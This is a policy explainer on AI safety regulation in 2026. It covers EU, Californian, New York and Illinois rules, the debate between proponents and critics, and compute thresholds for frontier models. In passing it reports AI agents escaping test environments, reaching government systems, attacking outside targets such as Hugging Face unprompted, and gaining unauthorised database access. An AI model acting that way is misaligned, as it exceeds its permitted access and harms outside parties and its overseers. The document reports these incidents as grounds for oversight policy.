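# Safety and Security Requirements for AI Systems as a Means of Public Control

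## What public control of AI means and where rules can apply

Until recently, the companies that build the most capable AI systems decided for themselves how safe those systems had to be. Governments began to take over part of that decision in 2023. As of December 2026, the European Union, China, South Korea and the US state of California have rules in force that impose duties on AI developers, and rules in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The duties range from publishing a safety plan to letting a regulator examine a model. Proponents of regulation want such duties to bind every leading developer, and want public authorities to be able to check compliance and enforce them. Critics, including the current US administration, worry that regulation will hinder innovation.

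Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. They can write, program and analyse across many fields. Each law defines the term in its own way, usually by the amount of computing used in training.

### Control, safety and security

Public control means the ability of an accountable government to set limits on AI, find out whether developers meet them, and compel a change when they do not. A government can hold one of these abilities without the others. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026) lets federal agencies examine an advanced model before release only if its developer agrees. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, but the developer writes the plan. The European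 Commission, the EU's executive, comes closest to having all three abilities. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, ask for access to a model and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Ownership is separate from regulation. A state can regulate companies in which it holds no share, and it can pay for AI computing without placing any safety duty on it. In New York, for example, the State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts duties on private developers but exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research computing project.

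Engineers also speak of controlling a model, but in the narrower sense of getting it to do what its developer intends through training, monitoring and limits on what it can access. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws, uses the word this way when it lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among catastrophic risks. This kind of control gives the public only limited protection, because a model that follows its developer's instructions perfectly will also follow bad ones, and the public has no say in the instructions unless a law provides one.

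Safety here means preventing harm from what an AI system does or what people use it to do. Security means protecting the system from theft, tampering and attack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from a Washington think tank, instead counts measures "against malicious use" as security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives encoding human values in a model as its example of safety and defending AI against cyberattacks as its example of security. Different agencies will therefore interpret "safety and security" differently if a rule doesn't define the two terms.

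Safety and security also depend on each other. Someone who steals a model can run it without the filters that the developer placed around it, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. A model that copies itself out of its developer's computers is both a safety problem and a security problem. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats that case as an insider threat.

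### From training to release

A frontier model starts as an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, with more or less random values. In the first and longest phase of training, the developer runs text, computer code and often images through the model. The model predicts the next piece of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process is repeated over trillions of pieces of text and takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In a second phase, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that gets high scores from people or automatic checks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Californian definition counts both phases, so a developer cannot stay under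 the compute threshold by shifting work from the first to the second.

Rules can apply before training ends. California's statute covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a sufficiently large model and intends to use the required amount of computing power. Developers must notify the European Commission once they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. This requirement is much weaker than a licence, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons but not what the model can do. Rules at this stage are limited because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. A law therefore has to rely on quantities that a developer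 can know in advance, such as computing power and revenue.

Testing starts during training and intensifies towards the end. Developers look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm. For example, they ask the model about biological weapons or have it try to break into computers on an isolated network. They also attack their own safeguards to test them. A law can specify who runs these tests, what access the testers get, and what must happen after a bad result. California's statute covers some of this by requiring large developers to describe how they set capability thresholds, assess a model against them, and review the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively in-house. Its definition of "deploy" also excludes sharing a model mainly for evaluation, so a company can let outsiders test a model without triggering the duties that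 come with release. The federal executive order seeks government access at the same stage, for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners.

A company can use a new model internally for months before any customer does, to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Outsiders rarely see this stage, and a rule that begins at release doesn't cover it or any accidents that happen during it. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office. In New York, a small difference in wording gives the state this decision, because the regulator has to agree to any alternative schedule. The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. Its definition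 of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen reproduce, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that a company only ever uses internally may therefore fall outside the Act, even though the duty to notify begins during development.

A developer can release a model as an online service or as an open-weight model. With an online service, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers and customers send requests there, so the developer can watch for misuse, quickly add a filter, or cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. California's definition of "deploy" covers both, since it includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". In both cases, the developer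 must publish a transparency report at or before release, and again for a substantially modified version.

What a government can do after release depends heavily on how the model is distributed. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A company that runs the model as an online service can comply within hours, but if it has published the weights, it can only stop distributing them, and the copies on other people's machines keep working. The decision to release an open-weight model is therefore the last point at which a rule can be fully effective.

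Rules can also apply to specific uses of AI, regardless of who built the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and lists a longer set of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. These rules protect people from particular applications but do little about a stolen model or an accident inside a laboratory, which is why the debate over frontier models has moved to the earlier stages.

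### Promises, standards, statutes and orders

The same measure, such as an outside test before release, can be based on any of four kinds of instrument, which differ in what they can compel.

A voluntary commitment does not by itself compel a company to do anything. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to write safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and limiting severe risks from their models. CSIS counts 20 signatories and cites an outside tracker that graded how well they kept their commitments, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. These grades depend on the tracker's judgement, but no authority could act on them even if they were undisputed. The federal executive order is an official act, but it also relies on voluntary participation and explicitly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing,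 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

A technical standard is an agreed document, usually from a standards body, that sets out how to do something properly. It gains force when a contract or law refers to it. California's law refers to standards only weakly, requiring a large developer to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards but naming none that it must meet. European law gives standards a larger role. A provider can follow a harmonised standard, which is written to fit EU legislation, as a recognised way of showing that it complies.

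Statutes can compel developers to act, but only as far as their wording requires. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and take steps to reduce them. California's version requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and lists ten topics for it to cover. Kodama and Chen conclude that this makes the developer's own commitments legally binding. That is an improvement on the Seoul promises, but the developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce a company's current commitments but cannot use this statute to require better ones.

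Regulators can order a named company to do something specific, such as hand over documents or take a model off the market. These orders need a legal basis, but it does not have to be a law about AI. The federal government's most forceful action on AI in summer 2026 relied on export-control law. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order had disclaimed any licensing power, the government blocked access by non-US citizens to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. Such orders work fast, but they give other developers little idea of how to avoid one.

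The EU's Code of Practice falls between these categories. Companies choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least its safety and security chapter, while Meta has declined. The underlying duties in the AI Act bind all of them whether or not they sign. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and it may face more requests for information.

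### The main instruments in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in operation; the other two start on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Governor Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois was the third state to act and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, also delays the duty to have a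 safety framework until 2028. It sets no such delay for incident reports or for the transparency reports due at release, so those duties start when the act takes effect in January 2027, as does the duty of large developers to file a disclosure statement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's reprint, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses to the dates listed in Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. It did not change the dates for the Commission's powers over the most advanced models.

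| Instrument | Status | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, applying in stages | Duties for general-purpose models: 2 August 2025. Enforcement of those duties: 2 August 2026. High-risk uses: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | In force | Enacted 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 |
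| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed; participation voluntary | 2 June 2026; access framework due 1 August 2026 |
| US Congress: H.R. 6356 and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Proposals, not law, in July 2026 | None |
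| United Kingdom | No statute specific to frontier models by early 2026; AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Institute founded November 2023, renamed February 2025 |
| China: Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | In force | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force | 22 January 2026 |

The entries for Britain, China and South Korea give only the starting point of each regime, so a drafter should check them against current national texts. The American state laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override them.

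### The order of the work

Anyone who drafts a requirement has to settle six things, each following from the last, as California's law shows in the case of stolen model weights. The legislature first decided whom to cover, based on training compute and, for the stricter duties, revenue. Second, it set the level of risk, defining a danger as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Third, it worded the requirement so that developers must publish how they secure their unreleased weights, without prescribing any particular protection. The fourth step, choosing the measures and building them in, is therefore left to the developer. Fifth, somebody must check that the measures work, and California makes the use of outside assessors optional. Sixth, the law is enforced through fines for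 a developer that departs from its own published account.

Mistakes at the start of this sequence affect every later step. An auditor can test a company's security only against what the rule requires, and regulators cannot penalize a developer that the definitions leave out.

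## Why proponents want binding controls, and what critics say they would cost

California's law lets developers choose their own safety measures. In autumn 2026 a parliamentary committee, a state governor, the head of an AI company and two members of the US Congress each put forward plans to let government make some of those choices. Some plans go further than others, but their proponents make much the same arguments, and critics raise the same objections about cost, competition and freedom.

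### What proponents ask for

The longest list of demands is in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only if their developers agree, and the committee points out that such cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

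The committee identifies ten gaps. British law does not define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, give the government a right of access to models, or require independent checks of developers' safety claims. Developers face too few controls on training, containment and internal use. They do not have to provide evidence of safety before release or report serious incidents. The government has no power to restrict or halt a deployment, and safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to compensation, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The committee doubts that any single approach can close all these gaps. It suggests combining targeted rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international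 convention.

California's proposals came out on the same day, 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving each to write its own. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work. The proposals are recommendations rather than a bill, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing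 as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains how the plan would work. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block a model's training, internal use or release. Amodei opposes a pause on AI development.

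Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The other three plans would let a developer proceed if it could satisfy an examiner, an option the ban doesn't offer. A ban still has to define what it covers, and critics say this one's definition is too broad. Reason magazine argued in the title of a November 2026 article that the bill "would criminalize today's AI".

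### Harm to outsiders, and whether liability is enough

The economic case for regulation is that AI developers bear only part of the harm their models can cause, so they have reason to spend too little on safeguards. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on patients and staff who never dealt with the developer. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and the release looks profitable.

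Incidents in 2026 made the concern less hypothetical. The Commons committee notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, without being asked to. The attacks did minimal economic damage, but the worry is about what more capable agents would do.

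David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March, answers that the law already deals with this problem. He argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, and he objects to an approval process that would supersede liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). There is a good case for this view. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however that harm came about, without requiring an official to guess in advance which safeguard will matter. A company with official approval, by contrast, may argue in court that it did everything required of it, which could leave injured people worse off.

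Proponents reply that liability works well for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. The trillion-dollar disaster in the example is none of these. Courts can also act only after the damage is done, and someone has to show which model caused it. Contracts further weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another British parliamentary report, finds that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm.

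A legislature can use both regulation and liability. From 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a claimant does not have to prove that the maker was at fault. The AI Act applies at the same time. Given Sacks's worry about approvals, a statute should still say expressly that passing a test is no defence to a claim for damages.

### What developers know, and why they race

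Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do because they see the training data, failed experiments and unpublished test results. Buyers of cars and medicines also know less than the manufacturers, so governments require disclosure or inspection. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University whom Stanton interviewed, says it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

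Critics can use the same fact to argue that regulators who know less than developers will probably write worse rules than the developers would write for themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of California's law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts part of this. It describes the law as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. On this view, regulators' lack of knowledge is a reason to start with access and disclosure, which don't require them to know the right rules already. It is also a reason to hire people, and the Commons committee concedes that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills.

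Competition can also discourage careful testing, even by a developer that knows the risks and wants to be careful. If one company spends three months on extra tests and its rival does not, the rival reaches customers first. Both might prefer that everyone test, but neither can bring that about alone. A binding rule removes this disadvantage by imposing the same delay on both. Amodei describes the competition as a commercial race to the bottom. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he warns that even if most frontier companies behaved safely, a single one that did not would be enough to endanger the public.

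Amodei also offers evidence against his own argument. He believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads to others through the market. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, and the better it works, the less a law has to do. It probably works better for practices that are cheap and visible to recruits than for months of delay, which are expensive and hard for recruits to see.

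Sacks argues more bluntly that Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves the frontier, so if they do not want superintelligence to exist, they can simply agree not to build it. He rejects their request for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as a request to "form a cartel". His argument has some merit. Without any law requiring it, Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones. Two companies with a comfortable lead could do much more.

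But the objection also weakens Sacks's conclusion. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product do look like a cartel, and they are accountable to nobody for the terms. A public rule made through open procedures avoids that problem and also binds companies that would never have joined a private agreement. If private agreements are suspect and a company can hold back alone only when it has a lead, legislation is the only remaining way to slow everyone at once.

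### Harm that nobody can undo, and who should decide

Some mistakes are irreversible, since nobody can recall published weights, a stolen model or an engineered virus. Waiting before an irreversible step is valuable in itself, because new information may arrive while the choice is still open. A rule that requires evidence before such a step can therefore be worthwhile even if most of these steps would have turned out harmless.

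Critics object that delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei gives a personal example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, each month of unnecessary delay means deaths that could have been prevented. Since both disaster and delay can do irreversible harm, the comparison depends on how likely the disaster is, how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, and how long the delay lasts. Amodei, who knows the systems well, thinks an extra year or two spent making models reliable would greatly reduce the risk, though this is his judgement and has not been measured.

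Since nobody can calculate the answer, it matters who decides. Proponents argue that accountable bodies should decide what risks the public bears. The Commons committee said such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A company's managers owe their main duties to the company, and people harmed by a bad decision cannot vote them out.

Opinion surveys suggest that many people share the unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published in October, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found a negative leaning in all of them. In one, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were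 somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls measure general sentiment, so they don't show whether respondents would support a particular law, pay more for a service, or accept falling behind China.

California tried another method, an online consultation that it opened to every resident in May 2026. Holding AI companies accountable for harm was among the three themes with the strongest support, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The participants chose to take part, so their answers may differ from those of Californians in general. Such a consultation can provide a range of specific concerns, such as the request that the state make companies "open up their black box".

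Civil libertarians object that governments can also abuse their power. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official who can block a model might do so because of its answers about the president. A licensing agency would also know a lot about what private systems can do, and could favour companies that cooperate with it in other ways.

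This objection is serious, but it counts more against vague powers than against legislation. The federal government needed no AI statute to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and refusing to pass one leaves such powers in place and unregulated. To address the concern, Amodei's plan would require a "well-defined administrative process" for any decision to block a model. Legislators could also require written reasons, deadlines, a right of appeal and a list of permitted grounds that excludes the opinions a model expresses.

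### What the rules would cost

The Commons committee calls its report *Guardrails for growth* because it thinks regulation can pay for itself. Using estimates from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, it calculates that AI could raise growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if individuals, businesses and public institutions trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged this trust.

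The £400 billion is an estimate of what AI could add, though, not of what regulation could add. The committee's argument also depends on how much adoption depends on trust and how much trust depends on law, and the OECD figure doesn't measure either. Consumers have taken up chatbots quickly even though they tell pollsters that they distrust the technology. The argument is more convincing for hospitals, banks and public bodies, which have to justify what they buy and could do so more easily if an independent examiner had checked the product.

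The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, even though no state has regulated technology more aggressively, and that this proves regulation and innovation are "fully compatible". The figure does not prove this, because California's law on frontier models took effect only in January 2026, long after most of those companies had settled near their investors and staff. It does make it hard to argue that the existing law has driven the industry out so far.

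Direct estimates of compliance costs are more precise, but they cover a different kind of rule. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission made this forecast before anyone had complied with the rules, and it concerned products such as recruitment software. It is a poor guide to what months of outside testing would cost a frontier developer, because the main expense there is probably delay rather than paperwork.

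Research on other industries gives better evidence about behaviour, because economists can observe what companies did. Three especially relevant studies largely support the critics.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company to enter a new category of device waited about seven months, or 34%, longer than later entrants. Small companies were also less likely to go first. Critics fear similar effects from an approval process for AI. However, the delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it fell considerably once the regulator had published objective guidelines. This suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what the regulator wanted, which well-drafted requirements can reduce.

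*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019, before and after the EU's privacy law took effect. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study estimates the losses to app users and makers, but not the value of the privacy gained. The law also applied to even the smallest developers, unlike most rules for frontier models.

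Exempting small companies can also discourage innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour laws that apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below that size innovated less, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimate that the laws reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%, with most of the loss in small improvements rather than radical inventions. A revenue threshold in an AI law could have a similar effect on companies approaching it.

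None of these studies involves a technology whose failure could cause a catastrophe, so they measure the burdens of regulation but not the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. Drafters can still apply their lessons by publishing the criteria before the duty begins, exempting small developers, and avoiding a sudden jump in obligations at the threshold.

### Large companies, open models and China

When a large company asks for regulation, it is reasonable to ask what it gains. "Regulatory capture" means that an industry, or its largest members, comes to shape the rules in its own favour. One way this can happen is through rules that impose high fixed costs. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a team of 30 compliance staff, but a start-up cannot. In February 2024 the House of Lords communications committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture, according to SCL, a society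 for technology lawyers.

Critics can also point to Anthropic's role in drafting legislation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said on 7 December 2026 that his team had turned the company's proposals into federal legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it. He had not read the text, and he admitted that the team had gone beyond its intended task. Companies often give legislators draft wording, and their technical knowledge can improve it, but the practice is awkward for someone who argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

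Whom a rule burdens is a better guide to whether it is good than its proposers' motives are. A rule that applies only to the few companies at the frontier, and grows stricter as capability rises, burdens the companies proposing it more than it burdens a start-up. Regulatory capture is a greater danger when a rule applies to every company. By this test, California's recommendation of baseline standards for all AI companies needs more scrutiny than Amodei's plan for frontier companies, even though the recommendation comes from a government rather than a competitor.

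The objection is strongest for open research. Many companies and universities download and adapt open-weight models instead of training large models of their own. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) recounts how Sacks made the case on a podcast in July. He cited two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that took Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and trained it further on their own data. He pointed out that no data goes back to China once a company runs the weights on its own computers. He objected to proposals to treat such models as tainted by theft of intellectual property, which he said would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI.

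Safety rules could do similar damage if they require developers to monitor users or withdraw released models. Developers of open models can do neither, so such a requirement would amount to a ban on releasing them. Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit, and independent researchers would lose the ability to examine a model's weights. Proponents reply that a dangerous open model is impossible to control for the same reasons. Both points are true, and they suggest basing the strictest duties on a model's measured dangerous capabilities instead of on whether it is open.

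Sacks's examples are also relevant to the argument about China. If American companies already rely on Chinese models, slowing American developers might shift more of the world to systems that Western governments have no authority over. The Commons committee shares part of this concern, because most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and it expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to spread. A national rule can cover products sold in its own market but cannot stop a foreign laboratory from training a dangerous model.

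Amodei accepts that authoritarian states must not be the first to develop powerful AI, so he thinks halting development is undesirable. He would instead combine domestic rules with measures to slow China down. The United States would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If these controls worked, American companies could take more time without being overtaken. If Chinese companies could get around them, the domestic rules would delay only American developers.

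How much this objection matters depends on the rule. Protecting weights from theft makes it harder for China to catch up, so it serves both aims. An incident report takes a few days of staff time. The objection applies mainly to long waiting periods and limits on the speed of progress, the parts of the plan for which an agreement with China would be most valuable. Sacks would add that the risks do not justify such limits. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears of harm were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

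### Acting early or acting late

That disagreement about the size of the risk cannot be resolved quickly. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament, notes continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Legislators therefore face what specialists call the evidence dilemma. According to the International AI Safety Report, an international expert review quoted in an analysis for the California Assembly, measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

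In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to write safety protocols before training, build in the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them. He then convened a group of researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and signed the milder SB 53 a few months later. In November 2026 he recommended independent testing and shutdown powers after all. Supporters of SB 1047 will conclude that the state lost two years. Newsom's defenders can answer that rules written in 2024 would have been based on guesses about systems that did not yet exist.

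Amodei's writings give the defenders some support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that safety advocates found it hard to design good policies while the effects of AI were uncertain, so they settled for measures that would reveal more or keep options open, such as transparency laws. He now considers those insufficient. He also thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

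SB 53 is an attempt to escape the dilemma by using regulation to gather evidence first. Ziosi and colleagues say that the law should not be the final step, and that its disclosures and incident reports should inform the stricter policies that follow. This approach imposes little burden if it turns out to be unnecessary. Its weakness is that a legislature may not act on the evidence before the harm occurs.

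By late 2026, the evidence was stronger for some dangers than for others. Ziosi and colleagues list documented cases in which models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. Legislators therefore have more than theory to rely on for cyberattacks and escapes from test environments, which makes the case for binding rules strong there. There is less evidence for a model permanently escaping human control, which would be far worse, but legislators who wait for proof may get it only when it happens.

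A legislature can repeal an unnecessary testing requirement, but it cannot undo a catastrophe that a requirement might have prevented. Repeal can still be difficult, because agencies and auditors who depend on a rule will defend it, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that premature action can entrench bad policy. The difference in reversibility favours acting early on duties that produce information or guard against irreversible steps, and waiting longer to prescribe detailed techniques that may soon be obsolete.

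Keeping rules up to date is harder. The Commons committee wants more flexible regulation, which in practice means letting a regulator change the details without a new statute. That is faster, but it gives officials the kind of discretion that worries Londono. Writing the details into the statute limits that discretion, but then the legislature has to approve every change. In Washington, a new AI statute is also unlikely for now. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Cohen expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override him.

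## Deciding which models and companies are covered

The European Union and California both start from training compute to decide whom to regulate. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, and a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would lower the state's threshold to match. Legislators could instead consider a model's capabilities, its developer's size or how people use the system, or they could let a regulator name the models. Each of these tests misses some dangerous systems and covers some harmless ones, so most laws combine several.

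### Counting operations

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, an online essay that uses this formula, lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as having 175 billion parameters and being trained on 300 billion tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

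By this formula, training a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25, operations. Only active parameters count, because many models use just part of their weights for any one token. The total is above the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which California counts, but that phase would have to use more than three times as much computing as the initial training before SB 53 applied.

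Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer knows how much compute a model will use before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that supports them, argues that larger training runs have produced more capable models and that more capable models bring greater risks. But developers differ in how capable a model they can build with a given amount of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

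Modified models pose a drafting problem. The text of SB 53 on the legal site CounselStack counts the computing used in the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this definition could make a start-up a frontier developer if it downloaded a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spent a few hundred dollars adjusting it. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering a fine-tuned version only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

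### Why a fixed line goes out of date

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A reply to that post observes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that exceed 10^26 operations.

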